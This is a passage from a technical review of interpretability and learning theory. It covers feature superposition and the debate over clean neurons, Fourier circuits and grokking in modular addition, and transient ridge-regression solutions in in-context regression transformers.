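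The λ term makes the prediction depend on the amount of data. The hexagon always has lower loss than the pentagon, but the free energy formula gives a range of dataset sizes in which a Bayesian learner should still use the pentagon. The formula was not fitted to the posterior samples used to test it, so this is a successful prediction about the posterior, apart from the uncertainty over the factor of ½. For SGD, estimates of λ tracked the transitions as they happened, but the theory did not predict which polygon a run would end in.

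### Whether real networks pack features this way

Elhage and colleagues offered the toy model as a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. They warned that it was very unclear which findings would generalise to real networks, and thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped popularise superposition, rejected it as an explanation for most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the standard examples were misread. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. He attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one concept and then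 to related ones as training continues. In one of his examples, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. He reports that the smaller versions did not combine unrelated concepts and instead learned coarser ones, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. In the toy model, by contrast, a shortage of dimensions makes unrelated features share space.

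The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Its percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing, and some of the closer checks used small samples. Cammarata describes any single score as a rough guide. His 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but the contrast is smaller than it looks. The blogger thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. A recount on GPT-2 XL itself, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, though the recount used different tools from the 2023 project.

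Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times also reports a worry that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that a neuron whose main function is harmless could do something else in combination with others.

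Nanda's objection about definitions is hard to settle by looking at what activates a neuron, because a general enough description can cover almost any two inputs. Later work looked at what neurons do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to the essay, grouped each neuron's activity by the computation it took part in. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one group, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds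 the name John.

These results count against the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but they are less informative about the toy model, for two reasons. First, its features are independent by design, so no two are more closely related than any others. The toy network could not have shown recursive generalization, because a neuron had no related concept to extend to, even if this happens in practice. Second, the toy model is about directions in a layer. Its individual hidden units have no meaning, because rotating the whole polygon leaves the loss unchanged. In a transformer, the closest counterpart to this layer is the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers.

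Clean neurons may even require superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 residual stream dimensions, so if most neurons write different concepts into the stream, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider the resulting interference between weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining its behaviour on one example.

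The extreme sparsity that makes the polygons exactly solvable is also unrealistic. When Tigges and colleagues kept just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons active in each layer's selected experts (the parts of the network chosen for a given word), the loss rose by only 2.9%. Even that sparse network has hundreds of active neurons per layer, whereas Chen and colleagues assume one active feature. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. When many features are active together, negative interference is no longer harmless, since it can cancel a feature that should be present. Predicting the geometry would then require knowing which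 features occur together, and Elhage and colleagues had no comprehensive theory for features that differ in frequency or are correlated.

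## Modular addition: why networks learn Fourier features

The toy networks in the previous section were given their features and only had to arrange them. In modular addition, a network has to construct its own features, since nothing in the data relates one number to another. There are three main explanations for why trained networks repeatedly construct sines and cosines. The task is also simple enough to check whether λ ranks memorising and generalising solutions in the right order.

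### Adding on a clock with seven positions

With modulus p there are p² possible addition problems. The experimenter trains the network on some of them and keeps the rest for validation. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking, the delayed jump to correct answers on the validation set, in small transformers trained on such tasks. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what one such network had learned.

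A modulus of 7 is small enough to follow the circuit by hand. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that each number n has the coordinates cos(ωn) and sin(ωn), with ω = 2π/7, or 51.4°. To add 3 and 6, the circuit combines products of these coordinates:

cos(3ω)cos(6ω) − sin(3ω)sin(6ω) = cos(9ω) = −0.223

sin(3ω)cos(6ω) + cos(3ω)sin(6ω) = sin(9ω) = 0.975

The resulting point lies at 102.9°, the position of 2, which is the correct answer. The circuit never has to subtract 7, because a full turn around the circle has the same effect.

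The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. The circuit can also use other frequencies k by replacing ω with kω, which places consecutive numbers k positions apart. Frequencies k and 7 − k give the same circle in mirror image, which leaves three distinct frequencies. The table shows the total scores when the network adds the scores from these three frequencies with equal weight.

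| Frequencies | Correct answer | Answers off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Lead over best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Every frequency gives the correct answer its highest score, but which wrong answers score nearly as high depends on the frequency. With modulus 113, a single frequency scores the correct answer only 0.0015 above the closest wrong one, so a network needs several. With all the frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same score. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a network can therefore represent the whole addition table with shared waves instead of p² separate entries.

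### Clocks and pizzas

Networks do not all combine the two numbers in the same way. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm above the "clock" and described an alternative, the "pizza", which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint has the angle ω(a + b)/2, and doubling that angle gives the angle of the sum. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the numbers are. For two equal numbers it is 1, and for 3 and 6 it is only 0.22. A pizza network therefore gets a weak signal from any frequency that puts the two numbers nearly opposite each other and has to rely on other frequencies for that pair, whereas the clock's signal is equally strong for every pair.

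He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on all 529 sums modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights followed a single cosine, cos(ωn + φ), and so did its output weights, with a phase of 2φ. Their theory covers neurons that square their input, and for these neurons the doubled phase follows from an identity:

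[cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ)]² = 2cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)]

Squaring doubles the phase φ, so the output weights need the phase 2φ to pick up the signal about the sum. The factor with x − y weakens this signal for some inputs, as in the pizza algorithm.

Each neuron also adds unwanted terms that depend on its own phase. He and colleagues found that neurons with the same frequency had almost evenly spread phases, so these terms cancel across the group. The factor with x − y does not cancel, and it adds false peaks at 2x and 2y. When a network with all three frequencies adds 3 and 6 modulo 7, the correct answer 2 scores 1.25, the wrong answers 5 and 6 score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. He and colleagues call the combined output a "flawed indicator function". The false peaks do little harm because larger weights increase the correct answer's lead.

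### The largest margin

A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between its score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong answer. Scaling up all the weights would increase the margin, so a fair comparison holds their overall size fixed. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by widening these gaps, so with weak regularisation it tends towards a large margin.

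*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), by Morwani and colleagues, proves that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons can reach the best possible margin only if every neuron's input and output weights use a single frequency. The networks they trained with weak regularisation approached this solution, and their weights matched the theory.

The modulus-7 example suggests that a large margin also favours using many frequencies. Suppose a network divides a total strength of 1 among the three frequencies. However it divides the strength, the correct answer scores 1 and the scores of the six wrong answers add up to −1, so the highest wrong score is at least −1/6. Equal shares bring it down to −1/6, which gives the correct answer a lead of 1.17, compared with 0.38 for a single frequency. This fits the network of He and colleagues, which used all 11 frequencies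 available at modulus 23, but not the transformers described earlier, which used only a few.

The theorem's measure of weight size may explain part of this difference. He and colleagues note that the theorem relies on a non-standard form of regularisation. The penalty is the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes. The output of a squaring neuron also grows with the cube of its size, so spreading the same output over many neurons doesn't increase the penalty. Ordinary weight decay sums the squares instead. With that penalty held fixed, ten equal neurons together produce only about a third as much output as one large neuron.

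The margin argument describes the solution training should reach if it keeps increasing the margin on the full addition table. It doesn't explain how or when a network that has memorised part of the table reaches it.

### Neurons that climb towards one frequency

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, follows the training process instead. In the two-layer networks he analyses, the hidden layer barely changes at first, while the output layer learns to fit the training sums using random hidden features. The network is memorising at this stage. The error signal that reaches the hidden layer then takes a form in which each neuron learns independently, by increasing the energy

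E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the inputs, σ(Xw) is the neuron's activation on each of them, and Ỹ contains the correct answers with their averages subtracted. A neuron has high energy if its activation varies with the correct answer. The utility in alternating gradient flows plays a similar role.

For squaring neurons and an odd modulus, Tian proves that every local maximum of this energy is a single frequency. To see why, suppose a neuron's weights have a fixed total length, with a share q of the squared length at one frequency and 1 − q at another. Products of different frequencies carry no information about the sum and average out, so the energy is proportional to q² + (1 − q)². This expression rises from ½ for an equal mixture to 1 for a single frequency, so a neuron that starts at q = 0.6 climbs to q = 1.

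The derivation uses the data, the architecture and the learning rule, but not the weights of a trained network. It came two years after researchers found the circuit, so it didn't predict the circuit in advance, but it shows that the form of the features can be calculated. The same theorem shows that for an odd modulus all the maxima have equal energy, so the energy can't be used to predict which frequency a feature will have.

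In Tian's analysis, almost no error remains to train the hidden layer once the output layer has fitted the training sums. Weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small, which leaves an error that is proportional to the strength of the decay and carries information about the task. In Tian's experiments at modulus 71, with 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the sums used for training, networks grokked with weak weight decay but not without it.

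The theory also predicts that features will form sooner if the output weights start at exactly zero, because random noise then no longer hides the useful part of the early error signal. Features did form sooner at moduli 41, 89 and 127, and in deeper networks the speed-up was sometimes about tenfold. This intervention is control in the sense defined earlier, but only over when the features form.

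He and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026 to competition within individual neurons of finite networks. They also describe grokking in three stages. The network memorises through a distorted version of this competition in the first stage, and weight decay removes the remaining noise and refines the frequencies over the next two. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) generalises their results to other operations, including ones where the order of the two inputs matters.

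### What symmetry does and does not force

If a goes up by 1 and b goes down by 1, their sum stays the same. Fourier waves suit this symmetry because shifting a wave by a constant only changes its phase. Schur's lemma implies that any linear map that commutes with all such shifts acts on each frequency separately. The personal post discussed in the first section concludes from this that a network has to learn Fourier features, but a network with random starting weights does not commute with the shifts, so the lemma does not apply to it.

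Training need not produce that symmetry either, because a symmetric loss can have asymmetric solutions. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² stays the same when w changes sign, but the sign change swaps its two solutions, 1 and −1. The symmetry of the loss guarantees only that transforming one solution gives another. In modular addition, a random training set also breaks the symmetry, because a shift turns some training sums into validation sums. A memorised table can fit such a training set without having the task's symmetry.

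A network can answer every possible sum correctly without Fourier features. For modulus 7, it can use 49 ReLU neurons, each of which responds to one pair (a, b) and adds 1 to the score of the correct answer. Neuron (3, 6), for instance, adds one input that is 1 when a = 3 to another that is 1 when b = 6, then subtracts 1, so its result is positive only for this pair. None of these neurons has a frequency, even though the network computes a perfectly symmetric function.

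*Harmonics of Learning* (2023) gives a more careful version of the symmetry argument. It proves that in certain kinds of network, if the function is invariant under a group of transformations, the weights must nearly coincide with the harmonics of that group. Getting the full Fourier transform also requires assuming that the weights are orthogonal. The theorem assumes the function is invariant and doesn't explain why training would produce such a function.

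Symmetry explains why all the frequencies tie in Tian's theorem when the modulus is an odd prime. Multiplying every number by the same constant preserves the addition table. Modulo 7, for example, doubling turns 3 + 6 = 2 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct. Doubling also turns frequency 1 into frequency 2, so if the training set contains every sum and the inputs encode all numbers alike, neither frequency has an advantage. Encoding the numbers unequally can break the tie. When Kunin and colleagues encoded them with a mixture of strong and weak waves, the network learned the strong frequencies first.

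### Which frequencies survive

If the data don't favour any frequency, the choice must depend on the random start, the order of the examples or which sums happen to be in the training set. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using networks that learn an embedding, a list of 128 values for each number, and pass it through two hidden layers. The random initial embedding contained some of every frequency. After training, only three to five frequencies remained, and the others had shrunk almost to zero.

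To find out why, Ding and colleagues reused the same starting embedding with different random weights in the other layers and different training sets. A frequency's initial strength in the embedding correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Initial strength therefore affects survival, but it doesn't fully determine it. In embeddings with just two frequencies of appreciable strength, training sometimes revived one of the others, which started close to zero.

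Frequencies whose strength held up best in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used the strength and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy shows skill only if the classifier's data contained similar numbers of survivors and failures. At modulus 59, which Ding and colleagues used in one experiment, there are 29 frequencies. If three to five survive, a rule that always predicts failure would be right 83–90% of the time. The interventions Ding and colleagues made on the embedding are better evidence.

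Whether a frequency survives training also depends on the other frequencies. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could not do the task. The loss was still high with two frequencies left and close to zero with three. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies.

He et al. found a similar competition inside each neuron. The frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the best phase alignment grows exponentially faster than the others and takes over the neuron. But their network as a whole kept every frequency. One likely reason is that only 11 frequencies compete, and they compete separately in each of 512 neurons, so each frequency is almost certain to win in at least one. In Ding et al.'s networks, all frequencies share one embedding under strong weight decay. Initial conditions matter in both cases, but the architecture determines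 whether a losing frequency disappears from one neuron or from the whole network.

### Formulas for λ that give the wrong order

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with higher λ to a generalising solution with lower λ. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, so a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with lower λ. They treat the timing of the move as a separate question about the optimiser.

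Their network has one hidden layer of K squaring neurons and trains on squared error. It has 2p inputs and p outputs, so by the formula given earlier for such networks, each neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ. This is half the number of independent ways in which the neuron's weights can change the function. If all the neurons are distinct and have no special relations to one another, the late, generalising solution has

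λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume, like Tian, that the hidden layer stays at its random start and only the output weights learn. Then

λ = p · rank(F)/2

where F holds the activation of every neuron on every input, and its rank is the number of linearly independent activation patterns. They show that this λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. For these values, the formulas put the memorising λ between 2,782.5 and 27,136 and the generic λ for the generalising solution at 80,896, which is the opposite of the claimed order. The memorising λ is in fact 27,136, the top of its range. A squaring neuron's activation contains the product of its weight for a and its weight for b, and this product can vary separately for every pair (a, b). Random neurons therefore stay independent until there are p² = 2,809 of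 them, and this experiment has only 1,024.

Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower λ if the trained network uses fewer distinct neurons than its width. Each distinct neuron contributes 79 to λ, so the generalising solution's λ falls below 27,136 only if it uses 343 or fewer, about a third of the network. In principle, 156 neurons are enough for all 26 frequencies, because six suitable neurons per frequency can cancel both the phase-dependent terms and the false peaks. But Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the width, and concluded that wide networks do not simply contain the small solution plus redundant neurons. λ would also grow this way if networks of every width used the same fraction of their neurons, even one below a third, and they did not measure that fraction. The reduced formula also leaves out any contribution from spare neurons, although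 a neuron with zero output weights can affect the loss as soon as those weights change.

The two formulas also count different weights, with the one for memorisation covering only the output weights and the one for generalisation covering both layers. Nothing in the paper, including the proofs, removes this difference. A separate theorem about networks linearised around their starting weights lets all the weights vary, but Cullen and colleagues do not calculate the value it gives for modular addition.

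Holding the hidden layer fixed in both cases makes the comparison fairer. If every hidden neuron has a single frequency, the layer can produce at most 209 independent activation patterns at p = 53, however many neurons it has. These are a constant, 52 patterns that depend only on a, 52 that depend only on b, and four products for each of the 26 frequencies. λ is therefore at most 5,538.5, about a fifth of the value for random features.

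| Solution, for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Weights that can vary | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, random hidden neurons | Output layer | 27,136 |
| Generalising, single-frequency neurons | Output layer | At most 5,538.5 |
| Generalising, 1,024 distinct neurons | Both layers | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 343 distinct neurons | Both layers | 27,097 |
| Generalising, 156 distinct neurons | Both layers | 12,324 |

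The claimed order therefore holds when only the output layer varies. When both layers vary, it remains unproven, and the generic value of 80,896 can't be right for this task. It implies 161,792 independent ways to change the function, but the 2,809 possible inputs have 53 outputs each, which gives only 148,877 output values. The count is too high because the formula distinguishes functions that differ only on inputs that never occur, such as one with two different values of a. Cullen and colleagues describe 80,896 as a generic reference value and say that real solutions may have a lower λ.

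### Tracking λ through 100 runs

The experiments don't depend on these formulas. Cullen and colleagues trained the network with 100 random seeds and repeatedly estimated λ with SGLD, using only the training data. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated λ then rose to a peak and fell as validation accuracy climbed. Similar curves appeared at other moduli, widths and training settings, and in an earlier hackathon project by Panickssery and Vaintrob.

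Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. During grokking it followed λ closely, peaking before validation accuracy jumped and declining afterwards. Once validation accuracy had levelled off, the estimated λ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise, which on its own would indicate that the solution was becoming less flat. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the loss grew steeper in the directions that still mattered.

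This tracking method improves on the measures of Nanda and colleagues because it doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. But when Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's settings, the estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values, so we can't use the curves to confirm any number in the table. They also compared λ with accuracy and loss rather than with the strength of individual frequencies, so the fall in λ could reflect the Fourier circuit forming, the memorised solution disappearing, or both.

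In runs with higher learning rates, λ peaked at a lower value and the delay between memorising and generalising was shorter. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fast training tends to avoid complex solutions, but stress that they have not derived this tendency from SLT. The pattern could also arise if larger steps just moved the network through the same solutions sooner.

### Grokking as a mismatch between two low-loss regions

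Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, propose a geometric account that does not use λ. (This is Yongding Tian, not the Yuandong Tian of the energy function.) They compare the region of weight space where training loss is below some threshold with the region where validation loss is below the same threshold. A run that enters the training region but not the validation region has memorised. If it later moves into the overlap, it groks. If the two regions nearly coincide, the network learns both sets together or fails at both.

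Since the data determine these regions, splitting the same sums differently could prevent grokking. Tian and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the sums modulo 97, and it grokked when the split was random. They then kept mirrored pairs such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 on the same side of the split, without changing the architecture, the optimiser or the amount of training data. Validation accuracy remained low in all ten runs, each with a different seed and split.

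They explain this by how much information the training set contains. Someone who knows that order doesn't matter can infer 6 + 3 from 3 + 6, so a training set with both contains less information than one with two unrelated sums. Tian and colleagues measured coverage, the share of unordered pairs with at least one version in the training set. Under random splits, complete grokking appeared as the training set grew from 40% to 45% of the data, which raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.695. When they instead varied how many pairs had both versions in the same split, it appeared as coverage rose from 0.648 to 0.680. The similar coverage ranges suggest that coverage predicts grokking better than the number of examples does, at least for this network.

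However, the threshold does not hold in general. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked with 30% of the sums modulo 113, a coverage of only about 0.51. They used weight decay, while Tian and colleagues used dropout instead, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The split with mirrored pairs may therefore prevent grokking only under certain training settings, or only within the experiment's 150,000 passes through the data.

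The evidence for the geometry is indirect. Tian and colleagues found paths between independently trained networks along which the loss on all the sums stayed below 0.0015, and they conjecture that the whole low-loss region is connected. They cite SLT as a reason to expect long valleys but note that it doesn't prove the valleys are connected. They couldn't measure the volume of the regions, so they instead trained networks to compute powers, x^y, at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the dataset grew, fewer combinations led to memorisation and more led to training and validation accuracy rising together. They also trained networks to do well on one half of the data and badly on the other, which became harder with more data. That could mean that the regions had become more aligned, or just that the larger task was harder to learn.

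Part of the account is true by definition, since any network that fits the training data but fails on the validation data lies outside the overlap. The experiment with mirrored pairs adds evidence, because it changes the outcome by changing only which sums the network sees. It also complicates the use of frequencies as a sign of progress, because some frequencies still stood out in the runs that never grokked, though less clearly than in a network that had grokked.

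## In-context linear regression: a solution that forms and then disappears

Transformers trained on linear regression problems can first learn a method that works for any such problem, then replace it with one that works only for the problems in their training data. This is the reverse of what happens in modular addition, where networks memorise first and generalise later.

### Two ways to work out a hidden rule

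Each training sequence has a hidden rule t, a list of D numbers. The network reads an input x₁, also a list of D numbers, then the output y₁ = t·x₁ plus noise, then x₂, y₂ and so on. It has to predict each output from the pairs before it, and the loss is the average squared error over all positions. The weights stay fixed while the network reads a sequence, so it must infer the rule from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

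The best method depends on where the rules come from. If every sequence has a new rule with entries from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate of the rule is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the inputs so far, Y holds their outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the rules instead come from a fixed list t₁, …, t_M, the best estimate is a weighted average of the list:

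t̂ = Σ pₘtₘ, where pₘ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. A network that uses it must store the list in some form. Both methods compute Bayesian estimates of the rule behind one sequence, whereas SLT's posterior is over the network's weights.

Suppose D = 1, σ² = 0.125, and the list contains only y = x and y = −x. The network sees the pair (1, 0.5) and has to predict the output for x = 2. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.5/1.125 = 0.44 and predicts 0.89. The dMMSE estimator gives y = x a probability of 0.9997 and predicts 2.00. That is the better answer if the rule is on the list. If the sequence comes from a new rule, y = 0.5x, the correct answer is 1, and more examples help only ridge regression:

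| Method | Prediction after one pair | After ten identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| dMMSE, slopes −1 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| dMMSE, slopes −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With the longer list, the two methods nearly agree. The number of rules on the list, M, is called the task diversity. As M grows, dMMSE approaches ridge regression, but for any finite M, dMMSE has the lower loss on the training rules.

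### The task diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of rules and tested them on new ones. With up to about 64 training rules, their eight-layer network behaved like dMMSE and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules increased further, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's do.

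Training the network on more sequences without adding rules made it more like dMMSE when the number of rules was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, training on more sequences made the network more like ridge regression, even though dMMSE would have had a lower training loss. Weight decay lowered the threshold. A smaller four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096, and making that network deeper or wider raised it.

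Raventós and colleagues also followed the smaller network during training. Below the threshold, its predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later moved away. The step at which they turned was roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of rules, so doubling M delayed the turn by about 39%. Above 1,024 rules, the predictions kept approaching ridge regression, even in runs of two million steps.

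They measured the loss along straight lines between trained networks and found a related difference. Networks trained on many rules were in the same low-loss basin as a network trained on unlimited rules. High barriers separated networks trained on fewer than 8,192 rules from the network trained on unlimited rules.

### Towards ridge regression and away again

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this turn in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters and the same initial weights. The number of rules in the training data ranged from 1 to 32,768, or was unlimited. Each rule consisted of eight numbers, and each sequence had 16 pairs. Every list of rules contained all the shorter lists, so every run included the first rule.

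To compare the networks' behaviour, Carroll and colleagues gave each saved checkpoint the same 512 sequences from this shared rule. They treated each checkpoint's 8,192 predictions as a point in a space of functions, so a training run became a path through that space. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points from all the runs varied most. The first direction mainly followed the loss. The second separated ridge regression from dMMSE, although the analysis had included neither method.

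These two directions contained only 27.5% of the variation. Random walks can also produce smooth curves with turning points in such plots, so Carroll and colleagues trust the turns only because the loss on new rules changed direction at the same time. That loss gave the following results:

| Rules in training | Path during training | Behaviour at the end | Step with lowest loss on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
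| 1 to 4 | Straight to dMMSE | dMMSE | 40 or earlier |
| 6 and 8 | Partly towards ridge, then away | dMMSE | 1,360 and 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge, then away | dMMSE | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Close to ridge, then partly away | Between the two | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 or more | To ridge | Ridge | 28,300 or later |

Ridge regression therefore both formed and later disappeared with 16 to 128 rules. The two methods differ most early in a sequence, when there are too few examples to determine all eight numbers. Predictions at the third to fifth positions contributed most to the second direction.

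### Simpler first, more accurate later

Carroll and colleagues explain the turn with the free energy formula, in which a solution with higher loss but lower λ can have the lower free energy until there is enough data. They assume that more training has a similar effect to more data. This is more natural here than in modular addition, because each training step used 1,024 new sequences, so the number of examples seen grew throughout the run.

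Their explanation depends on the number of rules. With few rules, dMMSE has lower loss and lower λ than ridge regression, so training should go straight to dMMSE. With an intermediate number, dMMSE has lower loss but higher λ, so training should reach ridge regression first. With many rules, dMMSE's loss is only slightly lower and its λ is much higher, so training should reach ridge regression and stay there for a long time.

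To test this, they used SGLD to estimate λ for the fully trained networks. When there were few rules, the networks that ended near dMMSE had a lower λ than ridge regression. Their λ rose with the number of rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary solution began to appear. The difference in loss between dMMSE and ridge regression also shrank, as expected.

Some of the measurements fit less well. The estimated λ of the dMMSE networks stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, though a longer list should take more information to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly implement dMMSE. The sampler also hadn't converged for some of the final networks trained on few rules, and the comparison relies partly on these networks. Estimates of λ made throughout training jumped near the turn in some runs, but the jump was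 weak or absent in runs with more rules, partly because λ was falling in all the networks around that time.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also supports the idea that simpler solutions come first. It studies sequences generated by Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the previous one. When the training data contained few chains, the network briefly identified the chain from how often each state occurred, then learned to identify it from pairs of neighbouring states. Both methods rely on memorised chains, so a temporary solution doesn't have to generalise.

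*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a similar account of the trade-off between loss and complexity, but its complexity penalty falls exponentially as the feed-forward layers get wider. This matches the paper's finding that wider networks came closer to the memorising solution.

### Why some networks never leave ridge regression

According to the free energy formula, the network should eventually switch to dMMSE for any finite number of rules, as long as it can represent dMMSE. The runs with 362 or more rules never switched. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one.

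The network may be too small to store that many rules accurately. Their smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, and Raventós and colleagues also found that capacity affected the threshold. Training may have been too short, but the runs near the threshold had their lowest loss on new rules at around 30,000 steps, long before training ended at 150,000. The networks may also have become less able to change as training continued, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian pattern here.

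The account also doesn't give a value for the threshold. Carroll and colleagues found it at a few hundred rules, while Raventós and colleagues found it at more than 16,000 in an eight-layer network. Both experiments used rules with eight numbers, 16 examples per sequence and a similar total number of sequences, but differed in network depth and width, batch size and noise level. A theory that predicted the final solution would have to explain how these differences move the threshold.

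### Five stages without a list to memorise

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in a smaller regression transformer with 51,717 parameters. Every training sequence had a new rule, so there was no list for the network to memorise. They smoothed the curve of estimated λ and divided training at the points where it levelled off:

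| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
| 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights near the output went to zero |
| 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More weights went to zero, including in earlier layers |
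| 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

The same stages appeared with all five random seeds. Measures based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries. The last change in λ may be noise, since estimates with different seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2.

The falls in λ coincide with what Hoogland and colleagues call collapse. A normalisation step before the output layer multiplies each of the 64 dimensions of the residual stream by an adjustable weight. During the third and fourth stages, many of these weights went to zero, as did weights in the output layer, so the network's prediction depended on only a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that many other weights then had little effect on the output, which would make the solution more degenerate and lower λ.

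Other parts of the network had begun to simplify earlier. The four input numbers and the output each enter the network through their own direction. Near the end of the second stage, one of these five directions began to fade, so the network stored inputs and outputs in almost the same four-dimensional space. Several attention heads also began to read from fixed positions regardless of the input.

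Hoogland and colleagues estimate how such changes could affect λ with a simple count. If a layer loses one direction, one weight for each output of the next layer becomes irrelevant, and each of these weights lowers λ by ½. With 64 outputs, λ would fall by 32. This count applies only if the direction disappears completely, but some of the directions in the trained network only weakened. Hoogland and colleagues did not establish that the collapse caused the fall in λ, or that it explains the whole fall.

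The collapse happened without weight decay, so it must have come from the optimiser, the architecture or the data. It is also hard to reconcile with the theories described so far. Linear networks learn functions of increasing complexity, and the usual transition in the posterior also raises λ. A fall in λ at nearly constant loss lowers the free energy, but a Bayesian learner with that much data should have preferred the simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation open.

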